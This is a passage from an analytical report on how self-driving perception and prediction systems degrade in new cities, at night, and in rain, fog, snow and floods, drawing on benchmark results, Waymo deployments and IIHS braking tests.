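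This failure can be avoided. *TerraZero* (2026) trained a policy by having it drive among simulated cars on maps, without human recordings to imitate. Trained only on American cities, the policy scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. The paper attributes this to rewarding progress along the lanes of whatever road the car was on, which taught the policy to follow the lanes rather than keep to the right. I find this plausible, but the simulator supplied the lanes. A car on a real street also needs a correct map, or perception good enough to work out which way each lane runs.

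### Predicting traffic in cities left out of training

Prediction models also learn from recordings, and drivers in another city may brake, merge and turn differently. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) provides 600,000 ten-second scenes for studying this, recorded by the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. A model receives a map and five seconds of surrounding road users' movements, and must predict where vehicles will go in the next five seconds. The input data has already been processed by a perception system, so the test isolates errors in prediction.

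All the training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted scenes that researchers use while adjusting their models come from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin. The final test uses scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Malinin and colleagues chose this design because companies save money by concentrating their fleets in a few places, so they face a shift whenever they expand to a new one.

The error here is the average distance between a vehicle's true path and the closest of up to five predicted paths. For a baseline that combined five models' predictions, it was 0.73 metres on unseen Moscow scenes and 0.92 metres on the shifted test scenes, an increase of 26%. At the end of the five-second prediction, the closest path was off by 1.49 metres in Moscow and 2.00 metres in the other cities. In the development cities, the average error rose by only about 9%, so the increase in one new city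 can be a poor guide to the increase in another.

These figures have two weaknesses as measures of place. They compare one model on different test sets, so the gap may only reflect less predictable traffic in Tel Aviv. The shifted scenes also include rain and snow while the Moscow ones don't, which mixes the effects of place and weather. Waymo's Kirkland scenes had a similar problem, where rain accounted for the apparent effect of place. Malinin and colleagues provide tools for dividing the data in other ways, so researchers could remove the effect of precipitation by comparing dry scenes from Moscow and Tel Aviv.

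### How robotaxis enter a new city

All these experiments test a model in a new place with little or no preparation, whereas robotaxi companies prepare for a new city before they open a service. Waymo (2023) described sending a small fleet to a new city, where specialists first drive the cars by hand. The cars then drive themselves with a specialist on board, who reports local peculiarities to the engineers. Meanwhile, the engineers test the software in a virtual replica of the city. Waymo also makes a detailed map of each city before it starts a service, according to *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit* (Wessling, 2025).

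San Diego is a good example of how long it takes to start a service in a new city. In January 2025 Waymo chose it as one of the first of ten new cities for testing, with about ten cars in each (Engadget, *Waymo to test its driverless system in ten new cities in 2025*, 2025). San Diego resembles places where Waymo already operated, and the company wanted to check that its system would do well there without much local driving data. It began preparing a service that November. In July 2026 Waymo announced rides without a human driver, first for employees and later for the public (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego*, 2026). It opened the service to everyone on 14 October (Waymo, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas, including San Diego (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage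 in 5 cities*, 2026).

The process therefore took 21 months from the first visit, or 11 from the start of preparations. Other cities follow a similar order. Waymo began in Chicago with mapping and manual driving, according to Fox Business' *Waymo to bring driverless cars to Chicago, eyes Midwest expansion*. Waymo says it prepared for Denver by spending several months mapping roads, training the driving system and building local teams (Hindustan Times, *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*).

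Wang and colleagues closed most of the detection gap between Germany and the United States with ten labelled scenes, which suggests why a small local fleet could be enough for common objects. Rare objects are harder. Engadget notes that fire engines and ambulances look slightly different from one American city to another. Ten cars may not encounter many of them in a few months. The cars would also have to handle traffic that keeps left in London and Tokyo, which Waymo includes in its list of cities, and in Singapore, where it has announced plans.

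Most of the available information on how well the preparation works comes from Waymo. Waymo's *safe routine ready autonomous driving in new cities* (2025) describes comparing the system's performance in each city with "a proven baseline" and refining the system where necessary. The announcement calls the step to driverless operation routine. Waymo has taken this step in more than ten cities, which is some evidence for the claim, because serious problems would have been hard to hide. But the announcement gives neither the baseline nor the results for each city, so outsiders can't tell how large the performance gap was on arrival or how much of it the preparation removed.

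Waymo's published safety figures aren't enough to settle the question either, because they compare its cars with human drivers across the cities where it already operates, and a new city contributes few miles at first. The independent data are too coarse. Hindustan Times reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration recorded an average of about 120 crashes a month involving automated driving systems in the first four months of 2026, up from 85 a month in 2025. These are national counts for all companies, and fleets were growing, so the increase is weak evidence about the risk per mile and no evidence about new cities in particular. Comparing each city's crash rate per mile in its first months with its rate in later months would be much more informative.

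## What does night do to cameras, LiDAR and radar?

Cameras depend on outside light, and there is far less of it at night. LiDAR and radar send out their own signals, so darkness hardly affects them. Yet on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, even LiDAR detectors lose almost half of their score at night. Darkness alone can't explain that drop, so the night scenes must differ from the day scenes in other ways too.

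### How a camera loses detail in the dark

Each pixel in a camera counts the photons that reach it while the shutter is open. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that receives N of them on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The electronics add noise of their own, equivalent to r photons. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) describes how clearly the pixel's value stands out from this random variation:

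SNR = N / √(N + r²)

Shade on a clear day receives roughly 10,000 lux, the unit of illumination, while a crosswalk under street lamps may receive 10. In an example with invented sensor values, a pixel with a read noise r of 3 collects 10,000 photons in one millisecond by day, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 100. At 10 lux the same exposure collects 10 photons and the SNR drops to 2.3, which makes a dark coat hard to tell from the dark wall behind it. Amplifying the signal brightens the image but also amplifies the noise.

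The camera can also keep the shutter open for longer. An exposure of 30 milliseconds collects 300 photons and brings the SNR back up to 17, but objects move in the meantime. The blur in pixels is

blur = f × v × t / Z

where f is the lens's focal length in pixels, v is the object's sideways speed, t is the exposure time and Z is the distance. Suppose f is 2,000 and a pedestrian 20 metres ahead crosses at 1.5 metres per second. She moves 4.5 pixels during the exposure, about a tenth of her width in the image. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, the whole scene smears by about 21 pixels, or two-fifths of her width.

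Oncoming headlights reduce the contrast in a camera's image because some of their light scatters inside the lens and spreads over the picture. Suppose a coat has a brightness of 2 units and the road behind it has a brightness of 1. If scattered light adds 10 units to both, they become 12 and 11. The coat, which was twice as bright as the road, is now only 9% brighter.

The headlight itself may be too bright to record. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest levels it can record in one exposure. If the pixels in the illustrative sensor fill up at 10,000 photons, its range is about 3,300 to 1, but a headlight can be more than 100,000 times as bright as a dark coat beside it. An exposure short enough for the headlight is too short to show the coat, and a long one turns the headlight and its surroundings solid white. Many car cameras combine exposures of different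 lengths to capture both, but a moving object is in a slightly different place in each.

Noise, blur and overexposure destroy information, and training can't bring it back. Night also changes the appearance of what the camera does capture. Some street lamps tint the whole scene orange, and low headlight beams light a pedestrian's legs more than her head. A model trained mostly on daytime images may miss her even though a person would find her in the same image. More night data would help with this second problem, but the Waymo Open Dataset has only 79 night scenes for training.

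### What LiDAR and radar can still measure

LiDAR works slightly better at night because sunlight contains the same infrared wavelengths as its pulses and adds background noise. Daylight makes no practical difference to radar.

Neither LiDAR nor radar can replace a camera. A typical LiDAR can pick out bright lane paint on dark asphalt, but it uses a single wavelength, so it can't tell a red lamp from a green one. Its points are also usually too far apart to make out the text on a sign. A camera can easily find lamps at night against the dark background, although an overexposed lamp may appear white.

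LiDAR also detects thin objects poorly because few pulses hit them. In *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, a LiDAR detector had an average precision of 1.1 on bicycles, compared with 24.5 for a camera detector. Those scores are old, and denser LiDARs put more points on a bicycle, but the gap shows why a car can't ignore its cameras after dark.

Radar is even coarser, and *nuScenes* reports no promising results from a detector that used radar data alone. *BEVCar* (2024) uses radar to support cameras instead, and reports an advantage over cameras alone in adverse conditions. Thermal cameras, which record heat, work even in total darkness, but they show no colour and have a lower resolution than ordinary cameras. They are also rare in research, making up only 3.35% of the sensors in Liu and colleagues' survey of driving datasets.

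### Dawn, dusk and low sun

At dawn and dusk the sky is bright while the road is dark. A camera exposed for the sky makes the road too dark, and one exposed for the road washes out the sky and any traffic light seen against it. The light also changes quickly, so a single trip can start in daylight and end at night.

Low sun ahead of the car overexposes part of the camera image and spreads glare over the rest. Low sun behind the car can make an unlit traffic lamp look lit. Low sun is also the worst lighting for a LiDAR, because direct sunlight adds the most noise to its receiver.

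The effect of low sun depends on both the hour and the direction of travel. At sunset, a car driving west may face the sun while one driving east on the same street has it behind. A time-of-day label therefore can't show whether a camera faces the sun, but researchers could calculate the sun's position from the time and place of a recording and compare it with the direction of each camera.

Studies also separate day from night differently. Sun and colleagues counted dawn scenes separately in the Waymo Open Dataset. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of pedestrian detectors, counted dawn and dusk images from BDD100K as daytime. If detectors do worse at dusk than at noon, counting dusk as daytime raises the daytime error and makes the drop in performance at night look smaller.

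### Day and night scores on nuScenes

The detection score on nuScenes is the mean average precision (mAP), which is the average precision for each object class, averaged over ten classes. A detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre. Scores on Waymo's data depend on how well the predicted and true boxes overlap, so the two aren't comparable. Researchers also test models on road layout, where the model marks areas such as crossings and drivable road on an overhead map. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the types of area.

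*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared camera and LiDAR models by day and by night. The table gives their scores, with the relative losses added.

| Sensor | Task | Day | Night | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Detection | 33.7 | 13.5 | 60% |
| LiDAR | Detection | 62.8 | 35.4 | 44% |
| Cameras | Road layout | 57.4 | 30.8 | 46% |
| LiDAR | Road layout | 48.9 | 37.0 | 24% |

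Newer models score higher than these both by day and at night, but they may still lose a similar share of their score at night. *X-Align++* (2023) reports that BEVFusion, which combines cameras and LiDAR, scored 62.7 for road layout over all conditions and 43.6 at night. The paper's own best model scored 65.7 and 46.1. Both models therefore scored about 30% lower at night than over all conditions.

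Combining sensors improves detection at night, but accuracy still drops. In their dataset survey, Liu and colleagues tested TransFusion, which uses both cameras and LiDAR. Its mAP was 68.9 on the whole validation set and 37.5 on the night scenes. The scores of two LiDAR-only detectors fell from 60.5 to 32.4 and from 60.8 to 33.9. TransFusion's lead over them shrank from about eight points to between four and five, but its proportional lead hardly changed.

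A model that relies heavily on its cameras can lose this advantage. *SemanticBEVFusion* (2022) uses objects outlined in the camera images to enrich the LiDAR data. It scored 1.1 points higher than BEVFusion during the day, but its performance worsened at night, which the paper attributes to poor images producing poor outlines. *ContextualFusion* (2024) accounts for driving conditions when combining the sensors, and reports a night mAP 11.7% above BEVFusion's. This suggests that part of the loss comes from how a model weighs its sensors, not only from what they record.

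### How much of the drop comes from darkness?

LiDAR detectors lose 44% or more on the night scenes in nuScenes, even though darkness barely affects the sensor. This is probably because the night scenes are harder in other ways or because the scoring penalises them, so the comparison between day and night may not isolate the effect of darkness.

The nuScenes validation set has few night scenes. *BEVCar* counts 602 night samples out of 6,019. A 20-second scene has about 40 labelled samples, so the night score depends on only about 15 short drives. As with Waymo's night scenes, an uneven mix of cities could account for part of the drop. *nuScenes* also reports that its night scenes contain very few objects and were harder for people to label.

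Some of the night samples are probably rainy as well. *BEVCar* sorts every sample into day, rain or night and puts 968 under rain. *ContextualFusion*, which treats each condition separately, has about 1,080 rain samples. The difference suggests that around 110 of the 602 night samples, nearly a fifth, were recorded in the rain.

Missing object classes can lower the night score even if the detector works as well as it does by day. *ContextualFusion* notes that the night scenes lack some of the ten classes. If the scoring software gives an absent class a zero, even a perfect detector can't reach 100. Under that scoring, if two classes were absent at night, a detector that scored 62.8 on every class present, by day and at night, would average 50.2 at night, a drop of 12.6 points. Missing object classes can't affect the road-layout scores, where the LiDAR model lost only 24%.

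The LiDAR scores can serve as a rough control. At night, the LiDAR detector kept 56% of its daytime score and the camera detector kept 40%. Suppose other differences between the day and night scenes caused the whole LiDAR loss and lowered the camera detector's score by the same proportion. Darkness itself would then have lowered the camera detector's score by about 29% (1 − 0.40 / 0.56), instead of 60%. The same calculation for road layout also gives 29%. For the older detectors in *nuScenes*, which lost 36% with LiDAR and 55% and 58% with cameras, it gives 30% and 34%.

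These estimates agree well, but they all come from the same dataset and rely on the same assumption. That assumption would fail for scenes with distant or thin objects, for example, which would not reduce both sensors' performance by the same proportion. Still, about 30% is a more plausible estimate than 60% for how much darkness reduces a camera model's performance.

Results on the aiMotive dataset also suggest that LiDAR detection needn't get worse at night. In HyperAI's *3D Object Detection On Aimotive Dataset*, a collection of published scores, a LiDAR-only detector has an AP of 75.7 on highways by day and 75.4 at night. A detector with LiDAR and radar has 76.6 at night, and adding cameras lowers this to 73.0. The night and highway scenes may differ in traffic, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of darkness either.

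A better experiment would match day and night scenes by weather and object type as well as city, and would include a detector trained on plenty of night scenes. Any remaining drop in that detector's performance at night would come from the images themselves.

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss at night?

Li and colleagues tested eight camera-based pedestrian detectors on street photographs from four datasets. They labelled pedestrians as adults or children and as men or women, and used existing skin-tone labels for the American images in BDD100K. They left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, so the results exclude many of the hardest cases. Of the images with labelled pedestrians, 4,409 were from daytime and 1,524 from night. The table gives the miss rates, averaged over the eight detectors.

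| Pedestrians | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

These averages combine two kinds of detector with very different miss rates. The four general detectors, which find many kinds of object, missed 8% of adults by day and 13% at night. The four designed specifically for pedestrians missed 29% by day and 63% at night. Researchers often develop pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, a set of images taken entirely by day, so dataset shift is a likely cause. Some detectors may also miss fewer people because they make more false detections, but Li and colleagues could not measure false detections reliably.

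Children were harder to detect than adults, both by day and at night. At night, Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate for adults, 6.8%, but still missed 33.8% of children. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up fewer pixels. Comparing children with adults of the same height in the image would show whether size explains the whole gap. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes earlier work by Brandao that used older kinds of detector and also found higher miss rates for children.

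The evidence that night widens this gap is weaker. The gap grew from 22 to 25 percentage points, but the published percentages imply that the night images included only about 71 children, so chance alone could move their miss rate by about 11 points in either direction. In relative terms, the gap narrowed, because the miss rate doubled for adults and rose by about half for children.

The detectors missed women at almost the same rate as men by day, but at night their miss rate was 3.4 percentage points higher for women. The night difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors. The night sample contains well over a thousand people of each sex, so this result is less likely to be due to chance.

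The findings on skin tone changed after they attracted wide attention. In August 2023, King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for lighter-skinned pedestrians, with a larger gap in low light. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Greater risk of being hit* gives the figure as 7.52% and lists the same numbers of images and labels as the current version of the paper. But in the current version, the detectors missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned and 29.7% of darker-skinned pedestrians overall. The miss rate was also slightly lower for darker-skinned pedestrians at night, and neither difference was significant on average.

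The current paper therefore doesn't support the claim that these detectors are worse at finding darker-skinned pedestrians at night. It doesn't rule out a moderate disparity either, because the night sample included only about 119 people labelled as having darker skin. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* describes a separate study in which two other detectors made more correct detections for lighter-skinned people. These studies all tested research models on single photographs. A robotaxi also has LiDAR and captures a pedestrian in many frames, so its miss rates could be very different.

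### Emergency braking on dark roads

Tests of automatic emergency braking in production cars show how a whole system performs in the dark. The system slows or stops a car when the driver doesn't react to someone ahead. The results don't carry over directly to driverless cars, because the system only assists a human driver and driverless cars usually have more sensors.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research body funded by American insurers. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that emergency braking for pedestrians reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. In the earlier IIHS study behind this finding, described in RevZilla's *Reflective gear may confuse emergency braking driver aids*, cars with and without the system had the same odds of a night-time pedestrian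 crash where there was no artificial light.

In the track tests, IIHS drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing their path at night. IIHS varied the dummy's clothing and the lighting at the crosswalk, up to the federally recommended 20 lux. The table shows how much two of the cars slowed on average with their low beams on. A reduction of 0% means the car didn't slow, and 100% means it stopped.

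| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

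The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda in 88%. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in all but one run, and in that run it slowed by 82%. A production car can therefore stop in time in the dark.

More light clearly helped when the dummy wore black. On the unlit crosswalk, high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. But the Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10, and neither car slowed at all when the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Human drivers recognise a person quickly from the movement of such strips. IIHS researcher David Kidd thinks the moving strips probably confused the cars' sensors, but IIHS doesn't know exactly why. The strips may have been so bright that they hid the outline of the body, which would be a problem of dynamic range.

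Before these tests, the Honda had earned IIHS's "advanced" rating for avoiding pedestrians at night. The dummies in the standard rating test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda did not perform as well with other clothing. The strips in the new tests matched the pattern on road workers' outfits, but those outfits are usually bright orange or yellow, not black. IIHS has called for more research with the safety gear road workers actually wear.

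## What do rain, fog, snow and flooded roads do to a self-driving car?

Darkness hardly affects LiDAR, but rain, fog and snow degrade both LiDAR and cameras. Droplets and flakes scatter the laser pulses, wet surfaces reflect them away from the sensor, and dirt or ice can cover the sensor. Weather also changes the road, so a car that correctly detects ice or deep water may still be in danger if it drives as though the road were dry.

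### Rain or a new place?

Waymo's recordings from Kirkland differ from its original, mostly dry scenes in both place and weather. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of these two differences in *SPG*. (This is not the Xu who led the work on WOD-E2E.) They trained PointPillars, the LiDAR detector that Sun and colleagues used, on the original training scenes and tested it on three sets of frames.

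| Test frames | Rainy frames | Missing laser points per frame | Laser points per vehicle | Vehicle AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.5% | 23,000 | 306 | 56.54 |
| Dry Kirkland | 0% | 25,100 | 304 | 55.98 |
| Rainy Kirkland | 100% | 42,800 | 222 | 34.74 |

A LiDAR frame can hold up to 163,800 points, and a point is missing when the sensor gets no return from that direction. AP fell by 21.8 points, from 56.54 on the original validation set to 34.74 in Kirkland's rain. Judging by the dry frames, the new place accounted for 0.6 points of the drop and the rain for 21.2. Xu and colleagues also found no significant difference in object size, the factor that had caused most of the loss between Germany and the United States.

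The dry frames come from Kirkland's training scenes and the rainy ones from its validation scenes. This gave the detector no unfair advantage on the dry frames, because it had not trained on any Kirkland data. A more serious weakness is that about 98% of Kirkland's 19,730 labelled frames are rainy, which leaves only around 400 dry ones, or 40 seconds of driving. Two unusually easy drives could hide a real effect of location, so the 0.6-point figure is much less precise than it looks.

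The laser point counts are firmer evidence. Xu and colleagues also counted the points per vehicle in the rainy Kirkland training frames, which far outnumber the rainy validation frames. At every distance, vehicles in both sets had about the same number of points. The two dry sets also matched, although they came from different places. The number of points therefore varied with the weather rather than the location.

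Xu and colleagues did not report a detector trained in Kirkland's rain, so the 21-point loss is not a domain gap in the strict sense. Training in that rain would probably recover some of the loss, but not all of it, because training cannot restore returns that never reached the sensor.

Still, AP fell by more than the number of missing points would suggest. Vehicles in the rain had 27% fewer points on average. The number of points on a car falls with the square of its distance, so in dry weather a car would lose the same share if it were 17% farther away, at 35 metres instead of 30. Judging by how quickly the detector's dry scores fall with distance, that would lower AP by perhaps five to ten points. The loss of points probably varied a lot between cars, with some losing few and others losing a whole side. Rain may also change the strength of the returns, which the detector had learned from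 dry-weather data.

The loss grows with distance. Within 30 metres, the vehicle score fell by a quarter, from 84.4 on the original validation set to 63.1 in the rain. Beyond 50 metres, it fell by nearly three-quarters, from 28.2 to 7.7. A car at 40 mph covers 50 metres in less than three seconds, so the rain mostly reduces how early the car can detect other vehicles. Part of the loss matters less for driving because it comes from errors in the height of the boxes. When Xu and colleagues scored only the outline on the ground, the overall loss was 28% instead of 39%.

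Pedestrian scores fell further, from 55.2 to 20.7. With PV-RCNN, a more accurate detector, they fell from 65.3 to 24.5. There is no dry Kirkland score for pedestrians, so the rain may not explain the whole drop. The rainy validation set has only 20 scenes, and the people in them may differ from those in San Francisco in number, distance or clothing.

For vehicles, PV-RCNN scored 74.0 on the original set and 55.2 in the rain. Its score in the rain nearly matched PointPillars' score in dry weather, so a better detector can offset much of the loss from rain. These scores are from 2021 and no longer show what detectors can do. They also use the dataset's easier setting, LEVEL_1, which excludes vehicles with five or fewer laser points, even when rain is the reason they have so few. On LEVEL_2, PV-RCNN lost 29% of its score instead of 25%.

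### Filling in the missing points

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Semantic Point Generation (SPG), is a separate model that adds artificial laser points before the detector runs. It divides the space around the car into small blocks called voxels. For each voxel that contains laser points or lies near one that does, it estimates the probability that the voxel is inside an object such as a car or a pedestrian. It then places one artificial point in each voxel with a probability above one half, up to 8,000 points in total. The detector receives both real and artificial points, each with a confidence value, which is 1 for real points and the estimated probability for artificial ones.

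The model needed examples with known answers to learn where points are missing. Xu and colleagues created them from the original, mostly dry scenes by hiding all the points in a random quarter of the occupied voxels. The model had to predict which hidden voxels belonged to an object and what their points had looked like. Training used no data from Kirkland.

Hiding whole voxels imitates rain better than deleting single points, because rain leaves irregular holes in the point cloud. When Xu and colleagues instead trained the detector with 17% of all points removed at random, its score in the rain rose by only 0.8. This comparison is slightly biased towards their explanation, since vehicles in the rain lost 27% of their points.

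The model also has to learn to add points where the LiDAR recorded nothing, so during training, empty voxels inside a labelled box count as part of the object. They get half the weight of occupied voxels because a car doesn't fill its whole box. The complete method scored 41.56 on vehicles in the rain. It scored 39.22 without the hidden voxels, 38.09 without the extension into empty space, and 37.96 without the confidence values. The last result suggests that the detector needs the confidence values to distinguish guessed points from measured ones.

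| Detector | Object | Rain, without SPG | Rain, with SPG | Original set, without SPG | Original set, with SPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Vehicles | 34.65 | 41.56 | 57.27 | 62.44 |
| PointPillars | Pedestrians | 20.65 | 23.72 | 55.20 | 56.06 |
| PV-RCNN | Vehicles | 55.16 | 58.31 | 74.01 | 75.27 |
| PV-RCNN | Pedestrians | 24.47 | 30.82 | 65.34 | 66.93 |

(The PointPillars scores without SPG differ slightly from those in the first table, which come from another part of the same paper.)

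SPG raised every score, including those on the mostly dry original set. For PointPillars, the vehicle score rose by 6.9 points in the rain and 5.2 on the original set, so the gap between the two sets shrank only from 22.6 points to 20.9. The largest reduction was for pedestrians with PV-RCNN, from 40.9 points to 36.1. SPG seems to help in general with objects that have few lidar points, such as distant or partly hidden cars, and rain produces more of them. That makes it useful in any weather, but most of the loss from rain remains.

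Combining real points from five successive frames raised PointPillars' vehicle-detection score in the rain to 38.5, but required processing about 800,000 points at once. SPG added fewer than 6% more points and took 13 to 17 milliseconds per frame on a 2017-era graphics card, well within the 100 milliseconds between frames.

SPG can also add points where there is no object. In the rain, about 12% of the voxels it assigned to objects were background, compared with 9% on the original set. AP still rose, even though it penalises false detections, so on average these errors didn't outweigh the benefit of the added points. Anyone designing a planner would still need to know how often the added points lead to the detection of a car that isn't there, because a false obstacle can cause needless braking.

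### Why fog shortens a LiDAR's range

Xu and colleagues tested their method only in rain, although they mention fog and snow as conditions it might face. In fog, tiny droplets scatter part of the laser pulse on its way to an object and part of the echo on its way back. If the object fills the beam, the strength of the return at distance R is proportional to

exp(−2aR) / R²

where a is the share of light that the fog removes per metre. The factor 2 is there because the light crosses the fog twice, and R² accounts for the echo spreading out as it travels back.

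The value of a follows from the visibility V, the distance at which fog reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Setting exp(−aV) to 0.05 gives a ≈ 3/V, or about 0.06 per metre when visibility is 50 metres. The R² term is the same with or without fog, so a return from 30 metres has exp(−3.6), or 2.7%, of its clear-air strength. The table applies the formula to other distances and to a thinner fog.

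| Distance to the object | Return strength at 200 m visibility | Return strength at 50 m visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 30% |
| 20 m | 55% | 9% |
| 30 m | 41% | 2.7% |
| 50 m | 22% | 0.25% |

In the thicker fog, an object 30 metres away returns as little light as the same object at 180 metres in clear air. Suppose a LiDAR can just detect a dark car at 150 metres on a clear day. The formula puts its range at about 60 metres when visibility is 200 metres, and at 28 metres when visibility is 50 metres.

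That range limits how fast the car can safely drive. If it takes half a second to react and slows by 4 metres per second every second on the wet road, it can stop within 28 metres from about 29 mph. The real limit would be lower, because a few points at the edge of the range aren't enough to recognise an object. An operator could therefore keep a car running in fog by slowing it down, but driving that slowly on a freeway creates other dangers.

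Cameras lose contrast in fog. In daylight, light from an object crosses the fog once to reach the camera, so an object 30 metres away keeps exp(−1.8), or about 17%, of its contrast. Fog weakens a LiDAR's pulse about six times more because the pulse crosses it twice, but a LiDAR can work with very weak echoes, while a camera needs enough contrast to separate an object from the grey around it. At night, the car's own headlights reduce contrast further by lighting up the fog in front of the lens.

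### False points, stretched pulses and covered sensors

Droplets and snowflakes scatter some of the LiDAR's light straight back to the sensor. This backscatter can produce points in empty air, mostly close to the car, where the echoes are strongest. Fog tends to produce a diffuse cloud of points, while a large snowflake can produce a single point that looks as solid as one on a wall.

A detector trained in clear weather may mistake a cluster of lidar points from snowflakes for an object. Software can remove many of these points by deleting any that have no close neighbours. But a distant pedestrian may also consist of only three or four scattered points, so a filter strict enough to clean up heavy snow can delete people the car needs to detect early.

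The shape of the returned pulse can also help distinguish droplets from solid objects. A wall facing the sensor reflects the whole pulse at nearly the same moment. Droplets spread over three metres of fog reflect parts of it over about 20 nanoseconds, so the echo is longer and weaker. This explains the link Sun and colleagues found between weak, stretched returns and bad weather. Elongation alone is less reliable, because a surface at a shallow angle, such as the road far ahead, also stretches a pulse. SPG's inputs can include the strength and elongation of each point.

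Water, snow and dirt on a sensor can obscure the same part of its view until something removes them. A drop on a camera lens blurs part of every frame, and ice on a LiDAR's cover can block a whole range of directions. Combining several frames doesn't help much when the same area is missing from all of them. A driverless car has to detect and clear the dirt from each of its sensors itself. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes an automatic cleaning system with heating elements, meant to keep the sensors clear without the car having to pull over.

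### What radar can and cannot replace

Radar works much better than LiDAR in fog because its waves are far longer than the droplets are wide. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, the wavelength is about 4 millimetres, while a typical fog droplet is about a hundredth of a millimetre wide. Such small droplets scatter very little of the signal. Raindrops can be millimetres across and scatter more, but over the distances a car's sensors need to cover, radar usually loses much less of its signal than LiDAR does.

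The long wavelength also makes the radar image coarse. The angle of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For example, with an antenna 10 centimetres wide, the beam is about 2.2 degrees across, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. A pedestrian standing beside a parked car can then blend into the car in the image, and metal cars reflect radar far more strongly than people do. If she walks towards or away from the sensor, her speed can help separate her from the car, but radar measures movement across the beam poorly.

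In fog, radar can therefore detect an object ahead without identifying it, which is often enough to justify slowing down. Waymo's cars carry radar as well as cameras and LiDAR, so they would probably lose less accuracy in the rain than the LiDAR-only detectors did on the Kirkland scenes.

### Driving on snow

Snow also changes the scene the sensors record. It covers lane paint and kerbs, and ploughed banks narrow the street and hide people. Drivers may follow the tracks of earlier cars instead of the painted lanes. This is a concept shift for a system that relies on a stored map of those lanes.

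Low grip has a similar effect on planning. The distance a car needs to stop, leaving out reaction time, is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyres and road. With illustrative values of 0.7 for dry asphalt, 0.3 for packed snow and 0.1 for ice, a car at 25 mph needs 9, 21 and 64 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, a plan that leaves plenty of room on asphalt ends in a collision on ice, even if perception placed her perfectly.

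Waymo says its software can tell snow, slush, ice and normal road surface apart, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Each car also shares what it learns about the weather with the others in the city. Waymo tests these abilities in simulation and on closed courses, where it makes cars lose traction on ice, but it doesn't give error rates. It would be especially useful to know how often the software mistakes ice for wet asphalt, because the two can look alike and a car needs several times the distance to stop on ice.

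By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Overall, it had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles, over a thousand for every snowy mile. The snowy miles can supply many training examples, but they are too few to measure the risk of a crash. For example, a hypothetical fleet that averaged one crash every 200,000 miles would have a 78% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one.

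Waymo began driverless public rides in Denver in September 2026, starting with selected customers in an area of 60 square miles, according to CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*. But on 23 November the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions. Waymo says it sets rules for when its cars may operate based on local conditions, so it can serve Denver on clear days and keep its cars off the road during a snowstorm.

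Testing also moved to Alaska that month. On 5 November the governor welcomed Waymo's heavy-snow tests in Fairbanks, which use the Ojai van used in Denver and a Hyundai Ioniq. RedState's opinion piece *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026) quotes local reporting that a specialist sits at the wheel. The head of the city's transport planning body said the challenges there include ice fog, snowbanks and road markings hidden under ice.

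Independent evidence on winter safety will take longer. In KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026), Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed to Waymo's low rate of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists as promising. On whether the cars would also be safer in Denver's bad weather and roadworks, he said, "We'll see." Denver's first winter of service had barely begun, and crash rates from Phoenix or Los Angeles are weak evidence of how the cars will perform on ice.

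### Detecting a flood and driving into it

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down, but still drove into the water. The flood swept the car away, and nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026).

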